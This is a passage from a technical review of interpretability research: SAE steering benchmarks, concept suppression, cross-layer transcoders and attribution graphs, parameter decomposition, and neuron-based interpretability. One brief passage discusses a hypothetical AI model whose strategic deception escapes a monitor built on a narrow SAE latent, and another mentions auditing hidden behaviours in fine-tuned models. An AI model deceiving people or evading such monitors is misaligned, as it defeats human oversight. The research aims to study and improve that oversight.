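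*AxBench* compared SAE steering with other methods on a larger scale, using 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. The steered model responded to ordinary instructions, and a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. The table also gives detection scores, which measure how often a method ranks a random text containing the concept above one without it.

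| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| One direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

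In AxBench, SAEs steered much worse than prompting and fine-tuning, and somewhat worse than a simple difference of averages. But the linear probe, one of the best detectors, steered even worse than the SAEs, and choosing latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection without improving steering. A direction that detects a concept well can therefore steer poorly, as one would expect from Garg and colleagues' proof that the directions for detecting and steering a concept can differ. So a poor steering score is weak evidence against a latent. AxBench also took its concepts from automatic descriptions of the latents, so an SAE lost points whenever a description was wrong.

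### Choosing latents by their effects

Arad and colleagues argue that AxBench steered with the wrong latents. For each latent, they list the tokens that its direction most directly promotes. The latent's input score measures how often the tokens that activate it are on this list. Its output score measures how much more likely the most strongly promoted token becomes when they steer with the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

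In Gemma 2, latents with high input scores were mostly in early layers and latents with high output scores were mostly in late ones. Few latents scored high on both. For example, a latent in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Greatly increasing its activation makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an output score of 0.81 and makes the model write fluently about hair, but its input score is 0.

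Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. The average steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to AxBench's published scores, which were lower than their own results without the filter.

Filtering also removes concepts from the test. In another of their experiments, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the latents. The filtered SAEs were therefore tested on a smaller and probably easier set of concepts than the methods they were compared with. The result shows that one can predict which latents will steer well, but it doesn't show that SAEs can steer towards any concept one might want.

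*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found a similar gain from output scores. Across three models, average steering scores rose from 0.13–0.17 to 0.23–0.29. Selecting latents by how they change the model's confidence in its next token raised scores further.

Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels instead. They compared the Stack Exchange posts on which each latent fires with the tags people had given those posts, and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a steering strength for each latent. On several topics, the SAEs scored about as well as LoRA had on AxBench, but below prompting. Prompting also improved with the new labels, so some of the gain probably came from simpler concepts.

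Their method originally included a filter based on output scores, but removing it made little difference. Latents that reliably fired on a topic usually also pushed the output towards it. The two studies measured different things, so this need not contradict the finding that few latents have both high input and high output scores. A latent could fire throughout a post about baseball and promote "pitcher" without being especially active on the word "pitcher" itself.

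This is better evidence about latents than a single striking example, because labels based on when latents fire correctly predicted what they would do. But Jørgensen and Hansen used strengths of 100 to 575 on every token and describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model. Their experiments do not test whether the latents drive the output at their normal strengths. Causal editing in RAVEL does not test this either, and Korznikov and colleagues also obtained good scores on it from SAEs held near random directions.

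### Suppressing a concept

Suppression starts from values that latents take on ordinary text, so it comes closer to testing natural variation. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) tried to make Gemma-2-2B worse at recognising one concept, such as one of four parts of speech, without affecting related ones. They scored each attempt by the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the others. They applied the same methods to SAE latents and to the individual numbers in the model's activations.

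Their own method reduces a value according to how typical it is of the target concept. If π is the estimated probability that a value z came from that concept rather than another, the method replaces z with (1 − π)z. It leaves values far from the concept's usual range unchanged. For example, if the target concept is nouns, a latent with a value of about 5 on nouns and 1 on verbs would lose most of its value on nouns but little on verbs.

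With this method, SAEs did better than the original activations in 38 of 40 comparisons. With another partial method, they did better in all 40. But when Fereidouni and colleagues set the most relevant latents to zero, SAEs did better in only 19 of 40. On parts of speech, this full ablation scored 0 for every SAE, meaning it harmed the other three categories as much as the target.

Setting a concept's latents to zero did not work well, partly because concepts share latents. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents, roughly 18% of the 80 most active latents for each of four parts of speech were common to all four. The partial methods succeed by using differences in how strongly these shared latents fire. So the latents' values contain the information needed to separate the concepts, but this does not show that each concept has its own latent.

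The original activations are also a rather weak baseline for SAEs, since individual coordinates of the residual stream need not represent anything. A stronger test would compare SAE latents with directions fitted to labelled examples, using the same partial suppression for both.

### A replacement for the MLP blocks

Steering and suppression change a model's output without showing the steps in between. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, tried to trace these steps with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ is

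ŷ(ℓ) = the sum, over all latents i in layers up to ℓ, of z_i·d_i(ℓ),

where d_i(ℓ) is the direction that latent i adds at layer ℓ. Substituting these reconstructions for every MLP block gives a replacement model, in which attention works as before.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard because they included only cases where the original predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence.

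Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model to study a single prompt. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at the values the original model computed for that prompt. They also add a fixed error term at each layer to make up for what the transcoder missed. The local model then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly.

An attribution graph shows how the latents in this local model affect one another. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of the connection from latent s to latent t is

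A(s→t) = z_s·w(s→t),

where w combines the directions s adds with the direction t reads. All of t's incoming connections add up to its pre-activation. Because the full graph can have millions of connections, they keep only the most influential parts and group similar latents by hand.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, the graph has one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. Latents for "6 plus 9" lead to latents for "ends in 5", which combine with the estimate to give 95.

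The graphs often fail to give a useful explanation. Anthropic's companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reports satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried. One reason is that the method freezes attention patterns. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" but does not explain why attention selected that word, which is the interesting part. Error terms can also hide the explanation. When a request for malware was written with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms.

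### Same output, different mechanism

The exact match between the local replacement model and the original is no evidence that the latents are right. Even if every latent were zero, the error terms would supply the missing MLP outputs and the match would still be exact.

A good match without error terms is better evidence, but two models can produce the same outputs in different ways. Suppose variable A switches on B in the original model, and B switches on C, which determines the answer. In the replacement, A switches on both B and C directly. The same variables are active in both models on every prompt, so the models always give the same answer. But setting B to zero switches off C in the original and not in the replacement.

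A cross-layer transcoder can learn shortcuts like this because its latents write to many layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path through seven Copenhagen latents, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to latents in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model strengthens the Copenhagen signal layer by layer, the graph leaves those steps out.

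Ameisen and colleagues therefore checked their graphs by intervening on the original model. For 36 + 59, they reversed the sign of the latents for numbers ending in 6. Claude answered 98, keeping the tens digit but giving the last digit of 9 + 9. This supports the separate paths for size and last digit. But reversing the latents for numbers ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 we would expect by the same reasoning.

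These checks are fairly coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of latents and chose the layers where the effect was largest. They often had to set latents to negative values, which latents never take naturally. They also note that a direct connection between two latents is almost certain to pass, because with attention frozen it depends only on fixed weights. If latent A connects to B and B to C, the informative test is whether changing A in the original model also changes C as predicted.

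They ran two broader tests on the 18-layer model. In one, they ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts. The graphs' estimates of how much one latent influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. This is good evidence that the graphs identify important connections, though the test compared only the sizes of the effects, and some of the agreement probably comes from direct connections.

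The other test made the same change to the local replacement model and to the original, then compared the results layer by layer. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Agreement got much worse over later layers, especially in the size of the changes. Larger transcoders matched the original model's outputs more often, but by this test they were slightly less faithful to how the original model produces those outputs.

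More recent work with transcoders has mostly reported other measures. *CLT-Forge* (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B and reports a replacement score of about 0.8, meaning that about 80% of the influence on the output flows from the input tokens through latents rather than from error terms. This is well above the 0.61 reported for one example graph in *Circuit Tracing*. But the score is calculated from the graph itself, so a graph full of shortcuts could also have a high score.

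*DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLP blocks of an image generator with transcoders and used no error terms. The resulting images kept the composition and style of the originals but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that replacing only the late layers of a vision transformer had little effect on accuracy, while replacing every layer for all tokens reduced it. These are demanding tests of whether transcoders preserve outputs, but they don't show whether the original model uses the same steps.

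### What would identify a latent

To show that a latent matches a variable the model uses, an experiment would have to rule out the alternatives described above. The table lists five requirements.

| Requirement | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The latent matters at its normal strength | Patch in values that it takes on other prompts, and check that the output changes by the predicted amount |
| The effect is specific to the latent | Compare it with changes of the same size to other latents and in nearby directions |
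| Later layers do not read an overlapping or correlated variable instead | Change each part of the latent's direction separately, and use prompts where the correlated variables come apart |
| The latent carries the whole variable | Hold the latent fixed and vary the rest of the activation, and check that the behaviour stays the same |
| The effect spreads through the model as predicted | Measure changes several layers later, without freezing attention |

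Changing many latents at once could disturb the model whatever they represent, so the comparison latents need to be similar to the tested ones in other respects. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares the tested set with random sets that have the same number of latents in each layer, drawn from outside the groups that match a concept.

Finding no effect from ablating a latent can be misleading, because other parts of the model may compensate or the latent may never have fired, as in Bal's toy experiment. A large effect can also mislead, since removing one latent may disrupt a cancellation among several.

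The fourth requirement is easy to overlook because a latent can have exactly the predicted effect whenever it fires and still fail to fire when it should. For example, Gemma's "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short". Experiments limited to words that activate the latent would not have found this gap.

The weekday experiments by Engels and colleagues come closer to meeting these requirements than most steering experiments, because the researchers moved activations only between positions that real weekdays occupy. However, they intervened on the weekday plane as a whole, so the result is evidence that the model uses the plane, but not that it uses the individual latents that span it.

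## Evidence from the model's own neurons and weights

An SAE learns from activations, which depend on both the model and its input text. The weights don't change with the input. If a model computes with a feature, some of its weights must write that feature's direction and others must read it. Researchers can therefore also look for a model's units in its weights and in the neurons they connect.

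### Features that belong to the model

In the post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features …?*, Stefan Heimersheim distinguishes model features from SAE features. An SAE learns whatever directions help to compress activations, whether or not the model computes with them. Suppose developers trained a language model on text that excluded Wikipedia, and someone then trained an SAE on the model's activations for Wikipedia articles. Heimersheim would expect the SAE to find a latent for Wikipedia's citation style, even though nothing in the model's training would have led it to dedicate a direction to that style.

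The difference could matter for monitoring. In Heimersheim's second hypothetical case, an SAE trained on a model playing strategy games finds a latent that seems to represent strategic deception. But the model has no such feature, and its deception comes from a broader feature for power dynamics. Anyone who used the latent to monitor the model would miss deception outside those games.

Heimersheim proposes a test in which someone receives five real SAE directions and five made-up ones with similar properties. They have to use the model's weights to identify the real ones, with at most one prompt and no dataset. This is easy in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues because each column of the weight matrix is a feature direction.

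*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) comes fairly close to this in a real language model. It approximates how several attention heads in GPT-2 small summarise the surrounding text, using one sample text to calibrate the estimate. It then uses the weights to find first-layer neurons that respond to properties of that context, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The method can find neurons that do not fire on the sample text. But the first layer is the easiest layer for this, since a neuron there receives only token embeddings and the output of one attention block.

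### Splitting the weights into parts

Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Lee Sharkey and colleagues have been developing a more general approach, called parameter decomposition, since 2025. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, apply it to a whole language model for the first time. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents:

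W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent responds to one direction v in its input and adds one direction u to its output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate mechanisms that share dimensions. The subcomponents and a remainder, which training keeps small, add up to the original matrix.

For every token, a separate network gives each subcomponent an estimated importance from 0 to 1. Training pushes these values down, so that few subcomponents count as important at once. It also multiplies each subcomponent by a number between its importance and 1, and penalises any change in the model's output. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 therefore stays as it is, while one with an importance of 0 may stay, shrink or disappear. Some of the multipliers are random, and others come from an adversarial search for the combination that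 changes the output most.

The output has to stay the same under every combination of these changes, which is a much stricter test than removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once. Suppose two subcomponents add 5 and −5 to the same output. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both have to count as important. A TopK SAE's loss has no comparable safeguard against latents that cancel each other out.

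The same rule discourages feature splitting. Suppose three subcomponents were full-strength copies of one mechanism, each marked as important on a different kind of text. The output would be correct with only the important copy switched on, but the rule also allows the other two to be on, which would make the output three times as large as it should be.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They gave the method 38,912 subcomponents, and it used about 10,000 of them. On average, 205 were important on each token. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents in place. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that had been used when the model first reached that loss.

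| What remains | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important subcomponents, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The figure for the 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4 was 10%, and that SAE replaced only one layer's activations, whereas this decomposition covers every attention and MLP matrix. But the comparison is rough at best because GPT-4 is much larger.

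Many subcomponents are easy to describe. One in the second attention layer responds to the word "it", and another to words such as "there" and "it" that often come before "is". Subcomponents can also span several attention heads, and the model attends to recent tokens mainly through one such pair. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed different query subcomponents from that layer, only removing the one in this pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. This query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens, so a method that looked only for rare features could easily have missed or split it.

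In another test, a language model had to pick out the one text that did not activate a unit from a set of texts that otherwise did. When Bushnaq and colleagues ignored importance values below 0.1, subcomponents scored about as well as transcoder latents. They also used the decomposition to edit by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions.

When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. This suggests that the experimenter's choice of size matters much less for this method than for an SAE, although different runs may not have found the same subcomponents.

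The decomposition was less robust against the adversary. The divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 25.3 after 160 steps, by which point the altered predictions bore little relation to the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but subcomponents that the method marks as unimportant can evidently matter a great deal in some combinations.

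Parameter decomposition's advantage over transcoders also depends on the training objective. With the usual objectives, it gave a lower loss for the same number of active units. This advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained and tested both methods on a matching range of objectives, although the transcoders were more prone to overfit whichever objective they were trained on.

Earlier versions recovered known mechanisms in toy models. In a language model, nobody knows the correct answer to check the results against, and Bushnaq and colleagues concede that one would first have to accept that "ground truth" mechanisms exist there.

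### Storing features and computing with them

Most of the superposition discussed so far involves only storing features, and the toy model recovers each one through its own ReLU. An MLP block with fewer neurons than features can't give each feature its own ReLU, so if it still applies non-linear functions to all of them, it is computing in superposition.

Suppose a block has to work out, for every pair among 200 features, whether both are present. There are 19,900 pairs and only 1,000 neurons. One solution connects each neuron to each feature at random, with a probability of one in ten. Each neuron then outputs

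ReLU(number of its features that are present − 1).

Each pair of features shares ten neurons on average, and a later layer can detect when both features are present by averaging those neurons' outputs. If only features 1 and 2 are present, all the neurons they share output 1, so the reading for that pair is correct. But the reading for features 1 and 3 is about 0.1 when it should be 0, because about one in ten of their shared neurons also connects to feature 2. If four features are present, such false readings rise to about 0.3.

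So 1,000 neurons can approximate nearly 20,000 logical operations, but the next block would receive the errors along with the answers. Each neuron would also be polysemantic, connecting to about 20 unrelated features and firing when any two of them are active.

Models could store features in superposition without computing in superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, defends this position for well-trained models close to full capacity. On this view, the residual stream compresses features by letting their directions overlap, but the MLP neurons do not. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefits, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP neurons do.

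Linsefors, who co-wrote *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, also points out that the decomposition in that work found fewer MLP subcomponents than the model has MLP neurons. The totals confirm this, since about 10,000 subcomponents were in use across the attention and MLP matrices combined, while the four MLP blocks have 12,288 neurons. If the blocks were computing many more functions than they have neurons, we would expect more subcomponents.

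But the count could be too low. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents carried out two unrelated computations, one when the input was strongly positive along v and the other when it was strongly negative. The count would also have excluded any mechanism that mattered on fewer than one token in a million. And a result from a small model may not hold for a large one, which has many more rare facts to store.

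### The case for neurons

Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, found the car circuit in InceptionV1 with Chris Olah in 2019. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had been wrong to interpret the circuit as superposition. According to Cammarata, no later neuron recovers the car signal from the dog neurons, and the signal's spread was ordinary generalisation. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

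A retraining experiment by Cammarata supports the argument. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with newer architectural features that help deep layers to learn, and 99 to 100% of its last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. The original neurons therefore can't have been hard to interpret simply because the network had too few of them for its concepts. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car. They did not start to combine unrelated things, although superposition predicts that they would.

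This seriously weakens the best-known example of superposition in a real network. It is less clear how far the result applies to language models, because a classifier with a thousand categories may need far fewer features than a model of all written text. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also reports some contrary evidence from vision. In AlexNet, principal components of the activations gave more complete and understandable explanations than neurons did. But AlexNet is older than InceptionV1 and lacks the improvements that Cammarata credits, so both results could be right.

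For language models, Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and calls them poles. Neurons in most current models have two sides because their output is a product:

neuron output = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x).

Here x is the input to the MLP block, g and u are the neuron's two input directions, and SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate that is either open or nearly shut. The second factor can be positive or negative, so the neuron's activation may be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others.

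In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. Roughly 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to gradual growth in what a neuron detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so the neuron might seem arbitrary to someone who saw only the final set of examples.

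In November, Goodfire published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The tests used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLP blocks consist of many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neuron activations in each layer's selected experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

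This rise is modest but not negligible. On the training curve of the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a 2.9% rise in loss would be equivalent to training with between 27% and 82% of the compute.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these connections into modes, or distinct functions. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Exceptions include a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

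AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, which Tigges and colleagues tested in several ways:

- A language model used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. As with SAE latents, random passages make this fairly easy.
- It then used the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token. Putting these simulated values into the model repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that such a repair could achieve.
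- It also wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

The last two are better evidence because the simulation has to be accurate enough for the model to keep working, and the new text shows that a description can be right beyond the examples it came from. Few evaluations of SAE latents test descriptions this strictly. But the simulation covers only strong activations, which are the easiest to describe.

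Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellows programme, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream. Each neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic judging by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the token "John" more likely.

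Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is decent evidence against the kind of sharing that superposition predicts. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so a neuron used for both cats and cars would add some of each whenever it fired, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted part.

They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were more spread out, and making the model get one wrong usually took changes to many neurons, though most of those neurons represented something related to that fact.

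### How many neurons, and how many jobs

The figure of 92.2% comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured what share of their neurons 23 open models have to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Within each family of models without experts, the share falls as the models grow. In Google's Gemma 3, it falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needs far more of them.

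| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The result for Goodfire's model also depends on which neurons are included. Besides its routed experts, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting the shared expert's neurons raises the share of active neurons kept under their rule from 7.8% to about 18%. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12%.

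Some of the apparent selectivity of expert neurons may come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, each expert's neurons seemed very selective on the tokens the router sent to that expert. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm, the neurons looked almost as selective. This result may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the router's choice depends much less on the token's identity.

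These counts are consistent with most neurons having a single function. A larger model could need more neurons because it applies more knowledge to each token, even if every neuron were perfectly interpretable. But the counts limit how useful interpretable neurons would be, because a person can't read an explanation that lists 286,000 of them for one token. SAEs typically use only 20 to 200 latents per layer, though with a larger error.

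A different weakness of the 90% estimate is that "one job" has no fixed meaning. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. Depending on the threshold, it could count as having one narrow job, one broad job or several. An automatic tool gave the same neuron some apparently unrelated jobs, but the tool looked only at the preceding text, so it missed that the neuron was often just predicting "boat" as the next word.

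Different definitions of "interpretable" probably also explain part of the gap between this estimate and older ones. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. It judged neurons mainly by the text that activates them, while the newer work also considers their effect on the output. The "John" neuron counts as interpretable only by the newer standard. Nobody has yet published an independent labelling of the same neurons, though inneratom-ai has announced one.

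The choice of text also matters, because a neuron with one clear role in ordinary text might have another that shows up only in strange text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used, and would like to see results on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Researchers want interpretability largely for unfamiliar situations like these.

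### Neurons and SAE latents side by side

One reason to train an SAE is that it should describe a computation with fewer units than neurons would need. Arora, Wu and colleagues at the non-profit laboratory Transluce tested this assumption and first reported their results in November 2025. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), they found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. They traced circuits (sets of connected units responsible for a particular behaviour) directly through the neurons. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject.

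A narrow task can use a hundred neurons even if a whole prediction uses hundreds of thousands. The count for a task such as verb agreement comes from comparing two similar sentences, which leaves out everything the sentences have in common. The counts by inneratom-ai include everything used to predict the next token.

Neurons also do reasonably well in practical tests. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap's companion post, chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, without labelled examples. The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than searches by keyword or similarity, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering models with them worked about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. SAEs have a broadly similar record as detectors, but they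 require training a second network.

Such results show that neurons are at least competitive with latents as a tool. They can't show which of the two is closer to the model's own units, though neurons and latents do seem to be different units. When Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained an SAE on a model built from sparse, mostly describable neurons, the SAE's latents matched those neurons poorly.

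Another option is to train models so that their neurons are easier to interpret from the start. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described transformers in which training forces nearly all the weights to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. The circuits for simple hand-made tasks were far smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss, and many neurons in the sparse models corresponded to natural concepts. But sparser weights made the models less capable at a given size. The researchers also had difficulty scaling beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

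The loss of capability suggests that ordinary models benefit from their dense connections. Superposition could be the reason, but so could any computation that needs many inputs, such as combining many weak pieces of evidence about the next word.

### 458,752 vectors in 4,096 dimensions

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, the residual stream could still contain a lot of superposition. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total. Each neuron adds its own output vector to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so there are 112 vectors per dimension, and at most 4,096 of them could be mutually perpendicular. If the neurons represented even one distinct thing for every ten neurons, those things would have to share dimensions.

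Whether neurons are polysemantic is therefore a separate question from whether the model uses superposition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Superposition can also occur when neurons are monosemantic, if they write overlapping directions into a crowded residual stream, as Linsefors expects.

The 458,752 vectors also form a dictionary that is already part of the model. The output of an MLP block is the sum of its neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by the neuron's activation, plus a constant in some models. An SAE's reconstruction is also a weighted sum of vectors, but the neurons' sum is exact and does not depend on a seed, a dictionary size or a sparsity penalty. Rotating the neurons would also change the model's behaviour, whereas rotating the residual stream would not. The neurons of an MLP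 block are therefore complete and arguably unique by the standards for canonical units. Whether they are atomic is disputed, and the Colorado neuron shows that at least some are not.

As a dictionary for the residual stream, though, the vectors leave out the token embeddings and everything the attention blocks write. They may also be the wrong units for what later layers read. The largest OLMo model in the table, which is about the size of Llama 3.1 8B, needs roughly 105,000 neurons per token. If that many vectors of equal strength pointed in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, interference from the others would typically shift the reading of any one vector by about five times its own strength. Later layers could not then pick out a single neuron's contribution.

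Real output vectors are presumably neither random nor equally strong. Many neurons may write similar directions, as Shone and Dunlap's results on facts suggest, and later layers would then read the group's combined output. In that case, the variable in the residual stream is the shared direction, not any single neuron's vector. An SAE trained on the residual stream might still be a reasonable way to look for that direction, even in a model with perfectly clean neurons.

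Crowding also makes the connections between units hard to read. The direct connection from one unit to another, called a virtual weight, depends on the dot product between the direction the first unit writes and the direction the second reads. In 4,096 dimensions, about 630 of 458,752 random vectors would have a cosine similarity above 0.05 or below −0.05 with any given reading direction. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They point out that even a perfect set of features would have interference weights, because the features still have to communicate through the same few dimensions.

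Anthropic's researchers had already seen that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens, because the two features each weight connects were never active together. To study such weights, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and scored each virtual weight by how much it affects the output and whether that effect helps. Both scores require running the model on text, so researchers cannot yet meet Heimersheim's standard of reading the connections a model uses from its weights alone.
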